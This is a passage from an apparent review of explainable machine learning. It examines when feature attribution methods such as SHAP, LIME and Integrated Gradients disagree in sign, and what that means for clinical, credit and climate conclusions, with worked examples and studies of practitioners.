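The most obvious objection is that the theorem describes the worst case. It guarantees that a pair of misleading models exists, but not that training would produce them. Few lenders would use the credit model that gives 2 extra points to everyone outside a narrow band of incomes. Proposition 3.10 and the experiments partly answer this objection, since neither relies on models built to mislead. But the proposition covers only one family of curves, and its error rate ranges from 1% to 31% depending on the baseline.

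Critics can also object to the rich model class. A reader who knows that the model is linear can recover its slope by dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out how much a reader has to know about the model for an explanation to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone allows.

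| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on how steep it is | A function with limits on both its steepness and how fast the gradient changes |
| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Marginal SHAP | A sum of one-feature trees of any depth | |

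These results apply to plain gradients, which Theorem 3.3 doesn't cover. They also hold for any finite number of explanations, so explaining a thousand cases instead of one doesn't help if the model could be anything in the middle column.

The gradient alone guarantees nothing beyond the instance, but a limit on how fast it changes lets us infer its sign over a definite distance. If the gradient is $s$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, it keeps its sign for a distance of at least $|s|/\beta$. In the fertiliser model, the gradient at three bags is −2 and $\beta$ is 2, so the output must be falling everywhere between two and four bags.

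Being informative is a weak requirement, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's behaviour in any region that contains some of the data, however small, so its sign may still not answer the reader's question. The test also requires certainty, so an explanation can fail it and still be a useful clue. Günther and colleagues say that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

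Nor does a simple model guarantee a safe reading. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or no debts. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and half have no debts, independently of each other. An applicant with a guarantor and debts gets approved, compared with an average approval rate of 3/4. The SHAP value for the debts is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{4}) + (1 - 1)\big] = -\tfrac{1}{8}$$

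The debts count against the applicant, but paying them off would not change the decision, because the guarantor is enough for approval. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes a similar small example, in which a feature gets a positive Shapley value although it is never needed to keep or change the prediction.

Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on the question they are used to answer. The −1/8 correctly measures how much learning about the debts changes the expected decision, averaged over the two orders, and the theorem doesn't affect this use. Sarpong and Commey restate another guarantee from Lundberg and Lee, called consistency. If a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, its SHAP value in the first model is at least as high.

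Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic, like an average or a p-value, and is useful only if people know which question it answers. They say attribution methods fail this test because they all claim to measure feature importance but give very different results. This is a fair criticism of a chart that labels its bars only as "importance", but it is too pessimistic about a method with a stated baseline, which does answer a definite question.

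### Later limits on what a sign can tell

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that an attribution method can't in general both point towards recourse, which is the direction people want, and be robust. A method is robust if a small change in the instance doesn't cause a large change in the attribution.

Suppose a model's only feature is $x$, and a person needs $x^2$ to reach 1 but can change $x$ by at most 1. From $x = 0.1$, only an increase works, so the attribution should be positive. From $x = -0.1$, only a decrease works, so it should be negative. If the attribution changes continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere between these two points. At least one direction works everywhere in that range, so a zero attribution fails to point towards an available change. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One solution they discuss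 is to return a set of attributions instead of a single one.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "stable" means that the ranking holds across different trained models. The paper describes its result as complementary to that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which depends on linearity instead of correlation. The 2026 result concerns the order of features across models, so it doesn't directly limit what you can infer from a sign about one fixed model.

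Even a plot of many SHAP values can mislead a reader about whether increasing a feature would raise the prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and 53-year-olds have values around zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But in one of the paper's examples, the prediction falls when age alone increases, even though the SHAP values seem to rise with age across similar patients.

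A small model shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be age and $b$ another risk factor, both measured relative to their averages and independent of each other, and let

$$f(a, b) = a - 1.5ab$$

SHAP gives each feature half of the joint part. For patients with $b = 1$:

| Age $a$ | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of $b$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

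As age increases, its SHAP value rises, but the SHAP value of the other feature falls three times as fast. A plot of the SHAP values for age shows only the rise. The plot matches the model's response only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can find the direction of a feature's effect without an attribution, by changing the feature, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing how the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the user has defined the task, repeated model evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

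For the field with three bags of fertiliser, half-bag steps from 0 to 4 give this response:

| Bags | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain | 0 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.75 | 4 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.75 | 0 |

When plotted, these points form a hill with its top at two bags. The field is on the downward side, so the farmer should use less fertiliser. The hill shape is also why the attribution methods gave opposite signs for this field.

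The whole curve takes nine predictions, including the original one. Three are enough to find the direction. The predicted gains at 2.5, 3 and 3.5 bags are 3.75, 3 and 1.75, so the gain falls as the number of bags rises over this range. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 sampled sets of features and 100 background cases needs about 200,000 predictions, although it covers all the features at once.

The number of queries stays small as long as only one feature changes at a time. With ten features and nine values each, one curve per feature takes 81 queries, because all the curves share the original prediction. Adding a grid for every pair of features brings the total to 2,961. Trying every combination would take about 3.5 billion queries.

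A finite number of queries can also miss changes in the model's output between the points tested. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they reduced this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to 55%. Querying every five percentage points would miss the narrow band, because no query falls between 65% and 70%. To be sure of hitting the band, the steps must be smaller than its width of 2.6 points, which takes about 39 queries over the whole range.

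Cheon and colleagues turn such queries into a score. For each feature, they take the changes a person could make and calculate the share that would lead to approval. In one example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for the number of loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. For continuous features, they test 500 random changes. If none leads to approval, they can be 99% confident that the true share is below 1%.

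They then checked how often the four features with the highest attributions included one that could change the decision on its own. For a logistic regression on a FICO credit dataset, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations included none. In many of these cases, no such feature existed for either method to include. Of the applicants the model denied, 22.2% couldn't get approval through any change, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two features. Among the remaining 41%, SHAP included such a feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

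These figures don't measure wrong signs, because a feature can have the right sign and still be useless for recourse. The applicant may be unable to change it, as with age, or changing it may not be enough to reach the approval threshold. Cheon and colleagues did find direction problems with a boosted-tree model on another dataset. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved by changing it, but only by lowering it by at least 581. A letter that listed income as a reason for denial would probably lead this applicant to try to earn more.

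One person's curve may not apply to someone else. In the model $a - 1.5ab$, the prediction rises with age if $b$ is below 2/3 and falls if it is above. To deal with this, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which are made by varying the feature for each of the 50 most similar patients and plotting the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines around the SHAP values. The SHAP plot is a reasonable guide to the direction for similar patients if the lines are close together, but doctors should not read it that way if they are far apart.

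### When the varied inputs are unrealistic

Changing one feature while the others stay fixed can produce unrealistic cases. In the earlier treatment example, treatment intensity and disease severity have a correlation of 0.9. Among patients whose severity is one standard deviation above average, 95% have a treatment intensity between about 0.05 and 1.75. A curve that varies their treatment intensity from −2 to +2 therefore consists mostly of predictions for kinds of patients that were very rare in the training data.

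The model does return these predictions, but the data may not have determined them. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. The models $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$ then make the same prediction for every real case. Raising $x_2$ alone does not change the first model's output but lowers the second model's output. Each response curve correctly describes its model, but accuracy on real cases cannot show which model to prefer.

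Marginal SHAP has the same weakness because it also runs the model on unrealistic combinations. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features are always equal, marginal SHAP can become uninformative even for simple models that are constant within each cell of a grid. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real case even though the model depends on it. To fix this, they average the absolute SHAP values over all combinations of the values each feature takes individually, including unrealistic combinations. A feature with a small average is then safe to discard.

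With direct queries, the analyst can at least choose which cases to test. Cheon and colleagues do this with explicit constraints:

- Age can't change on its own, but it rises when the length of someone's credit history rises.
- An applicant has exactly one type of housing, so switching one column on switches another off.
- Someone without a savings account has a savings balance of zero.

Such rules slightly change what is being measured. If age rises along with credit history, the result is the combined effect of both, which is closer to what would happen to the applicant but no longer isolates one feature. An analyst who wants to know how credit history alone affects the model's output should hold age fixed and mark the part of the curve where few or no real applicants lie.

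## How a conflict changes a clinical or scientific conclusion

A sign conflict matters outside the software only if it changes what someone concludes or does. The argument that it can has four steps:

1. Readers turn the sign of an attribution into a claim about direction, such as "this treatment lowers the patient's risk".
2. Two accepted methods can give the same feature opposite signs.
3. The two lists of numbers don't show which method answers the reader's question.
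4. The reader's conclusion therefore depends on which method someone chose to run.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Scientists do use the sign of an attribution to describe the direction of a feature's effect, and in climate research changing the baseline reverses those descriptions. But most published medical cases involve different rankings or different models, not opposite signs, and intensive-care clinicians were mostly untroubled by differing explanations.

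### From a sign to a claim about a patient

In the earlier treatment example, a model predicts risk as $f(t, s) = -t + 4s$, where $t$ is treatment intensity and $s$ is disease severity. The two features have a correlation of 0.9. For a patient with $t = s = 1$, marginal SHAP gives treatment an attribution of −1 and conditional SHAP gives it +1.25.

A clinician who sees the −1 might write that intensive treatment lowers this patient's predicted risk, while one who sees the +1.25 might write that it marks the patient as high-risk. The first statement is true of the model, whose prediction falls when treatment rises and severity stays fixed. The second is also true, but of the patients in the data, among whom those who get more treatment tend to be sicker. The second statement could help a ward manager who sees treatment orders but not severity scores.

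A doctor at the bedside usually wants to know whether the treatment is helping, and neither SHAP value answers that. Suppose frailty also raises risk, the hospital doesn't record it, and doctors give frail patients less treatment than others who are equally ill. A patient with severity $s$ typically gets treatment of $0.9s$, so the shortfall $0.9s - t$ is a clue to how frail the patient is. Here are three hospitals where this could play out differently:

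| Effect of one unit of treatment on risk | Effect of one unit of severity | Average risk from frailty, given $t$ and $s$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 0 | $-t + 4s$ |
| 0 | 3.1 | $0.9s - t$ | $-t + 4s$ |
| +1 | 2.2 | $1.8s - 2t$ | $-t + 4s$ |

Treatment helps patients in the first hospital, does nothing in the second and harms them in the third. All three sets of records produce the same model, the same gradient and the same two SHAP values. Even if everyone agreed on which version of SHAP to use, the doctor still couldn't tell which of the three hospitals the results came from. Finding out would take a clinical trial or data on frailty.

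### Signs that reverse in climate research

In one climate study, changing the baseline reversed a scientific statement. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a neural network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network takes a map of one year's temperatures, divided into 10,512 grid cells, and estimates what the global average temperature would be without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For one simulated map of 2022, it predicted 15.4 °C. The researchers explained this prediction with Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, using four baselines.

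| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in every cell | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions with both baselines, but their attributions are positive with the 1850–1880 baseline and negative with the 2070–2100 baseline. A scientist could therefore correctly write either that the Himalayas helped to make 2022 warmer or that they helped to make it cooler, because each statement compares 2022 with a different period.

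With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps, which Mamalakis and colleagues attribute to the simple network and the nearly linear task. But someone who compared Integrated Gradients using an 1850–1880 baseline with Deep SHAP using a 2070–2100 baseline would find opposite signs in many regions and might blame the methods instead of the different baselines.

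Another problem with a baseline of zero is that zero is an arbitrary point on the Celsius scale. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.001 degrees for each degree of warming in a polar cell at −20 °C. Gradient times input gives that cell an attribution of −0.02. If the same network took temperatures in kelvins, its predictions would be the same, but the cell's input would be 253 and its attribution would change sign, to +0.253.

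The maps also show why an explanation of a model can't be treated as a finding about the climate. High latitudes warm a great deal in these simulations but got almost no attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be reliable predictors for the network. Anyone who read the map as showing where the planet is warming would miss the polar regions.

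In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured how often signs differ in a system whose equations are known. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 model, a set of three equations that meteorologists use to study chaos. They then calculated from the equations what three kinds of method should give: a plain gradient, a gradient multiplied by the input, and gradients added up from a chosen baseline.

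Methods for each of the two kinds of contribution matched the sign of their own kind's reference in 90% to 100% of comparisons, but matched the sign of the other kind's reference in only 65% to 76%. Roughly a quarter to a third of the signs therefore depended on which kind of contribution the analyst asked for. Tiny attributions don't explain the difference, because these figures exclude the quarter of reference values closest to zero.

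Plain gradients differed even more from the methods that multiply the gradient by the input. The correlation between the two groups was between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs included. Even their absolute values agreed only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.35.

### Explanations that contradict medical knowledge

Doctors can compare an explanation with what they know about the body, but this may not be enough to decide between two signs. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) illustrate this limit in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*. They trained four models on US records from 2014 and 2015 to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and explained each model with SHAP. The models were about equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived, scoring between 0.816 and 0.871 on a scale where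 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One patient had a temperature of 40.6 °C. This fever was the second most important factor in favour of survival in the random forest and the logistic regression, but the most important factor in favour of death in the naive Bayes model, which treats features as independent within each outcome. The random forest and the naive Bayes model gave the fever opposite signs even though both wrongly predicted that the patient would die.

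The signs differed between models, so this isn't a conflict between methods, but the method may have contributed. For the logistic regression, Stenwig and colleagues calculated SHAP values assuming that features are correlated, and the treatment example shows that this assumption can reverse a sign. The regression's coefficient for temperature would show whether it did so here.

In three of the four models, low temperatures counted towards death and high ones towards survival, with the sign changing at around 36 °C. A logistic regression without extra terms can't assign a higher risk to both extremes. The naive Bayes model did, which fits medical theory better, but it was the worst of the four at separating patients who died from those who survived.

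Plausibility is also a risky way to choose between two explanations of one model. If the random forest does lower its risk estimate because of a fever, doctors need to know. They might miss this fault if they choose an explanation in which fever raises the risk because it seems more sensible. A positive sign for survival also doesn't mean that fever protects patients. Stenwig and colleagues warn that SHAP values don't imply causality, and treatment had already affected many of the measurements their models used.

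Other hospital studies have found differences in rank. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, compared explanations with clinical knowledge for two tasks: predicting children's readmission to hospital and predicting alerts that an adult's condition is about to deteriorate. For the deterioration alerts, the five most important features were:

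| Rank | SHAP, boosted trees | Coefficients, logistic regression | Deep Taylor decomposition, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Count of systolic readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Count of respiratory-rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
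| 5 | Minimum oxygen saturation | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Deep Taylor decomposition passes a network's output back through its layers to the inputs. The list it produces for the neural network shares two features with the SHAP list and one with the regression list. According to Brankovic and colleagues, experienced clinicians look at consciousness, breathing and circulation. The neural network's list is the only one that includes consciousness, but also the only one that leaves out blood pressure.

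These lists could draw a doctor's attention to different things, but the difference can't be attributed to the choice of method because each explanation came from a different model. The lists also add up explanations over all patients and omit the signs, so the study can't show whether any patient had a sign conflict.

The readmission results are also a reason for caution about trusting the most familiar model. The logistic regression's top five included only one of the predictors that senior health administrators had suggested, while the other two lists each included at least three. Brankovic and colleagues found this surprising because clinicians tend to accept logistic regression more readily than other models.

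### Conclusions about networks and clinical trials

The choice of method can also change a conclusion about a whole model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal. They wanted to know which network's explanations stay most stable during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adjusts the network to the task. For each image, they made a heatmap before and after fine-tuning and measured their overlap as the area highlighted in both divided by the area highlighted in either.

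| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients to mark the parts of an image that matter for a class. Three networks all separated the classes almost perfectly, but InceptionV3's explanations look most stable under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201's look most stable under Grad-CAM++. A hospital that wanted the network with the most stable explanations would therefore choose a different one depending on the method.

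The comparison covers 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, so corrected mistakes can't explain why the highlighted locations changed. The maps' values run from 0 to 1, so they can't conflict in sign.

Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 because its overlap hardly depends on the method. The overlap compares two stages of training within each method, so both scores would still be high if LayerCAM consistently marked one part of the lung and Grad-CAM++ another. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so a hospital that only wanted to rule out the least stable network would have reached the same conclusion with either.

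Researchers can also draw too strong a conclusion from a single method. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Liu and colleagues studied the eligibility rules for lung-cancer trials. According to *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022* (2022), they used the records of 61,094 patients to simulate trials with different combinations of rules. They calculated each rule's Shapley value, its average effect on the hazard ratio. The hazard ratio compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients, and a value below 1 favours the treatment.

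The study concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses this as an example of a common mistake, since its theorem covers the inference from a zero attribution as well as the one from a positive attribution. A small example shows how the inference can fail:

| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
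| Rule A only | 0.75 |
| Rule B only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Rules A and B each lower the hazard ratio by 0.05 when added first and raise it by 0.05 when added second, so each has a Shapley value of zero. But dropping either rule from a trial that uses both would lower the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.75.

Besides this reading, the study's practical conclusion rests on Liu and colleagues' simulations of trials with looser rules. In these, the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the average hazard ratio changed by only 0.05. Reviews differ on the direction of that change. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports a decrease, which would make the treatment look slightly better, and *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports an increase.

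A later paper, *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, cites the small differences in simulated hazard ratios as a reason to think that strict rules alone don't explain why patients outside trials do worse. The objection to the Shapley values doesn't affect that inference, which relies on the hazard ratios. The simulation study used only one attribution method, and its lesson is about the size of an attribution, not about disagreements over sign, rank or location.

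### What intensive-care clinicians said

The best evidence against the argument comes from people who would use these explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units and concluded that differences between explanations were not a major concern for them, provided that the alert was accurate.

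Participants saw a prototype of a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition triggers a hospital alarm. For each of two methods, it listed the three factors that contributed most to the warning. In one scenario, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the second method's list omitted it. In the other scenario, both lists included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently. The warnings were correct in both scenarios.

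Their reasons make sense for this kind of tool, because an alert leads a clinician to examine the patient whichever factor is listed first. Twelve of the 14 described explanations as a prompt to review the patient alongside other information. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. When they do, the last step of the argument fails, even if the explanations really conflict.

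Three participants, however, said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One senior doctor said disagreement between explanations wasn't a problem, but that information that seemed out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain". A junior doctor worried that clinical teams would use such tools as bargaining chips in disputes with each other. The counts include only people who raised a point, so the other participants didn't necessarily disagree with it.

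The study can't show how clinicians would react to opposite signs because its screens listed factors and their contributions but not whether each one raised or lowered the risk. Ranking heart rate and oxygen in a different order still suggests checking both, whereas disagreement over whether a drug raised or lowered the risk could lead to different prescriptions. The interviews also recorded what clinicians said about a desktop prototype, not what they did with patients.

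When an alert arrives, nobody yet knows whether it is correct, so clinicians have to rely on the tool's record. Eleven participants said they would build trust through repeated use, good results or accurate predictions. A good record is evidence about the tool's predictions, but it may provide little evidence about its explanations.

In the Lorenz-63 experiment, explanations from six of the seven methods were further from their physical references where the network forecast best. Small errors don't grow in the calm parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong relationships. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the explanations need checking even when the forecasts are accurate. Their test system had three variables, so it isn't clear how far this conclusion applies to hospital alerts. However, Rahman and colleagues gave participants the same problem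 in a clinical setting by choosing correct alerts whose explanations varied in quality.

Twelve participants also said they trust a tool more when it fits their own view of the patient. Clinicians who see two conflicting explanations may therefore choose the one that matches what they already believe. This can help them reject an absurd explanation, but it also means the conflict rarely changes their minds.

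### Experiments that measured decisions

Few experiments measure whether conflicting explanations change people's decisions, and the closest one used two models instead of two methods. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews and the same AI predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group also saw the words that supported each prediction. Another saw those words plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it.

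People who saw the second model's case agreed with the wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only one explanation, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that conflicting explanations reduce overreliance on AI without making people perform worse.

If accuracy really stayed the same, people must have lost about as many correct answers as they gained. Eight of the AI's predictions were wrong and 12 were right. If agreement with the wrong predictions fell by 12 percentage points, each person would gain about one correct answer, and agreement with the right predictions would have to fall by eight points to cancel that gain. People would then have become more sceptical of the AI in general, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

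The second model's prediction may also have mattered more than its explanation. No group saw the opposite prediction without the highlighted words, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a sign conflict, both methods explain the same prediction, so readers have no second one to follow.

A fourth group came closer to that situation. They saw highlighted words that counted for and against a single model's prediction, and they followed wrong predictions more often than people who saw the two models disagree. Mixed evidence from one model seems to unsettle people less than disagreement between two, although both sides of that evidence came from the same method.

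*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested 22 clinicians on diagnosing lung disease with a conversational AI system. The format of the explanation was linked to how long they took, how hard they found the task and how much they trusted the system. It had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but a study of 22 people could easily have missed a modest one. The explanations differed in presentation but didn't contradict each other.

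People may also understand explanations least for borderline patients and applicants, where a different reading of one feature is most likely to change the decision. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), participants understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases close to the model's decision boundary.

None of these experiments showed people opposite signs from two methods for the same prediction and then measured what they decided. We therefore don't yet know whether a sign conflict changes a doctor's treatment decision.

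### Different questions and a single decision

A common reply is that methods don't contradict each other if they answer different questions. Mamalakis and colleagues see this as an advantage, because each baseline lets a scientist ask a new question. For example, the Himalayas can make 2022 warmer than a baseline of 1850–1880 and cooler than a baseline of 2070–2100. Higgs and colleagues likewise describe their groups of methods as answers to distinct questions, not as better and worse attempts at a single true explanation.

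This reply is correct, and it removes the apparent contradiction for readers who know both questions, but readers often don't. According to Mamalakis and colleagues, geoscientists typically don't discuss the baseline when they use these methods. A map labelled "contribution to the prediction" then looks complete, although it doesn't state the baseline that the prediction is compared with.

Knowing which question each method answers may still not settle what to do. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is 95 today, it was 85 yesterday, and the ward average is 120. In a model where each point of blood pressure lowers the risk score by 0.01, today's pressure contributes −0.10 compared with yesterday and +0.25 compared with the average patient. The patient's blood pressure has improved but is still worse than average. A doctor deciding whether yesterday's treatment worked needs the comparison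 with yesterday, while one deciding which patient to see first needs the comparison with the average. If the screen shows a single bar for blood pressure, its designer has already chosen which comparison the doctor sees.

Elangovan and Ting accept that methods measure different things, but they argue that this makes a claim based on a single method harder to defend. A company that says its network has stable explanations has to name the method it used. They also ask what a hospital should do when one method makes a network look stable and another doesn't. The hospital can buy only one network, so calling the two results complementary doesn't help it decide.

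Both methods may also fail to answer the reader's question. The doctor in the treatment example has a correct SHAP value for each of two clear questions but still doesn't know whether to continue the treatment.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

When several methods are acceptable, whoever provides the explanation can choose the explanation that suits them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes how a provider can do this without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to another method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that relies on random sampling until it gives a welcome result. Each explanation remains technically correct, so an auditor who repeats the calculation with the same settings and random seed will find nothing wrong.

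An analyst can easily rerun LIME until it gives a feature the sign they want. Even if that sign appears in only one run out of ten, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing it at least once. In the breast-cancer study by Jansen and colleagues, LIME gave the number of lymph nodes removed the same sign in all 100 runs for only 8% of patients. For most of the other patients, an analyst could have obtained either sign by rerunning LIME.

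Changing the method gives the provider even more freedom to choose a favorable explanation. A hospital could defend its intensive treatment by publishing the marginal SHAP value of −1, and a lawyer for the patient's family could respond with the conditional value of +1.25, without either of them falsifying anything.

Goethals and colleagues mostly discuss counterfactual explanations, which list changes that would reverse a decision. They compared several algorithms on one applicant whom a model had refused credit. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only their other investments. A third changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. A bank accused of sex discrimination would have an obvious reason to show one of the first two explanations, because neither mentions sex.

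Such motives depend on the setting. When data scientists debug their own company's model, everyone wants to find the fault, and differing explanations can help. A lender and a rejected applicant, however, have opposing interests. Goethals and colleagues suggest that lenders might use explanations to hide discrimination, avoid blame or discourage unwanted customers. They describe what providers could do but don't measure how often they do it.

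Researchers can also choose the result that best supports their case. Elangovan and Ting point out that someone promoting InceptionV3 could report its overlap of 0.777 with LayerCAM and leave out the 0.643 with Grad-CAM++. A climate scientist could try four baselines and publish the map that best fits the paper's argument. This needn't be dishonest, since people naturally stop trying other methods once a map looks familiar and the result seems reasonable.

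Such choices are hard to detect because the recipient usually sees only the final explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem for counterfactual explanations. An applicant who gets a single attribution chart likewise can't tell whether the lender ran one method or several.

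## What to do when explanations conflict

Someone who has confirmed a sign conflict can match the two methods' settings, test which explanation is more faithful to the model, combine the explanations, explain different groups of cases separately, or retrain the model so that the methods agree. Matching the settings comes first because it takes little work and can show that the methods measure different things. The other options help with some conflicts, but several can hide a conflict without resolving it.

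### How practitioners choose

In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 13 people from universities and 12 from companies compared explanations of a neural network's predictions on the COMPAS data. Each saw five pairs of explanations. If they noticed any disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on, or that it depends, and gave a reason. Three reasons dominated:

| Reason for the choice | Share of answers |
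|---|---|
| The method is better in general, because of its theory, its stability or a more recent paper | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tables | 23% |

Reputation and habit account for 56% of the answers, and neither depends on what the explanations showed. Participants also favoured Kernel SHAP, picking it in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, while they picked gradient times input in only 7.0%.

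People who choose between explanations by intuition at least consider what the explanations show, but intuition can lead them to overlook a fault in the model. One participant remarked that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the model does rely on race, an analyst who prefers the more sensible-looking explanation will miss that reliance.

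Krishna and colleagues also asked the 14 survey respondents who had met disagreements at work how they resolved them. Seven used personal rules, such as choosing the method with the best documentation or the one that was easiest to implement. Five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The widely quoted figure that 86% of people use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 respondents.

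### Matching the settings and choosing by the question

Sarpong and Commey's protocol, described earlier as a strict test of what counts as a disagreement, can also resolve one. The analyst matches the two methods' settings one at a time and checks after each change whether the conflict remains.

For the field with three bags of fertiliser, where the model is $f(x) = 4x - x^2$, SHAP with all the fields as background gives +0.33, and Integrated Gradients from the average field gives −1. If the analyst reruns SHAP with the average field as its only background case, it also gives −1, so the analyst knows that the baseline caused the conflict.

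Matching doesn't show which baseline to use, though. If the farmer wants to know whether three bags were better than the usual two, the relevant value is −1. Someone who wants to know why this field's prediction is above the average prediction needs the +0.33. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one.

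Some settings can't be matched at all. A gradient has no baseline, so no change of settings will turn it into a SHAP value. Here the analyst has to choose by the reader's question:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Would the prediction rise if this feature rose slightly and the others stayed the same? | The gradient, or querying the model directly |
| Why does this case score differently from a particular other case? | SHAP or Integrated Gradients with that other case as the baseline |
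| Why does this case score differently from the average? | Marginal SHAP with the whole population as background |
| What does this feature tell us about the prediction, including what it reveals about other features? | Conditional SHAP |
| What could this person change to get a different decision? | Querying the model with changes the person can make |
| Would changing this feature improve the real outcome? | A trial or another causal study |

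Two methods can conflict even when the question is precise. In the earlier heart-attack example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare the patient with someone who has no symptoms, but SHAP gives chest pain +0.35 and Integrated Gradients gives it −0.1. The signs differ because the methods divide the joint effect of the two symptoms differently. In both methods, the two symptoms together change the output by −0.1, so the analyst can report that number without dividing it between the symptoms.

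Sarpong and Commey do not report how many real conflicts their protocol resolves. Its main advantage over the other options is that it records the cause, which someone else can check by changing the same setting.

### Testing which explanation is more faithful

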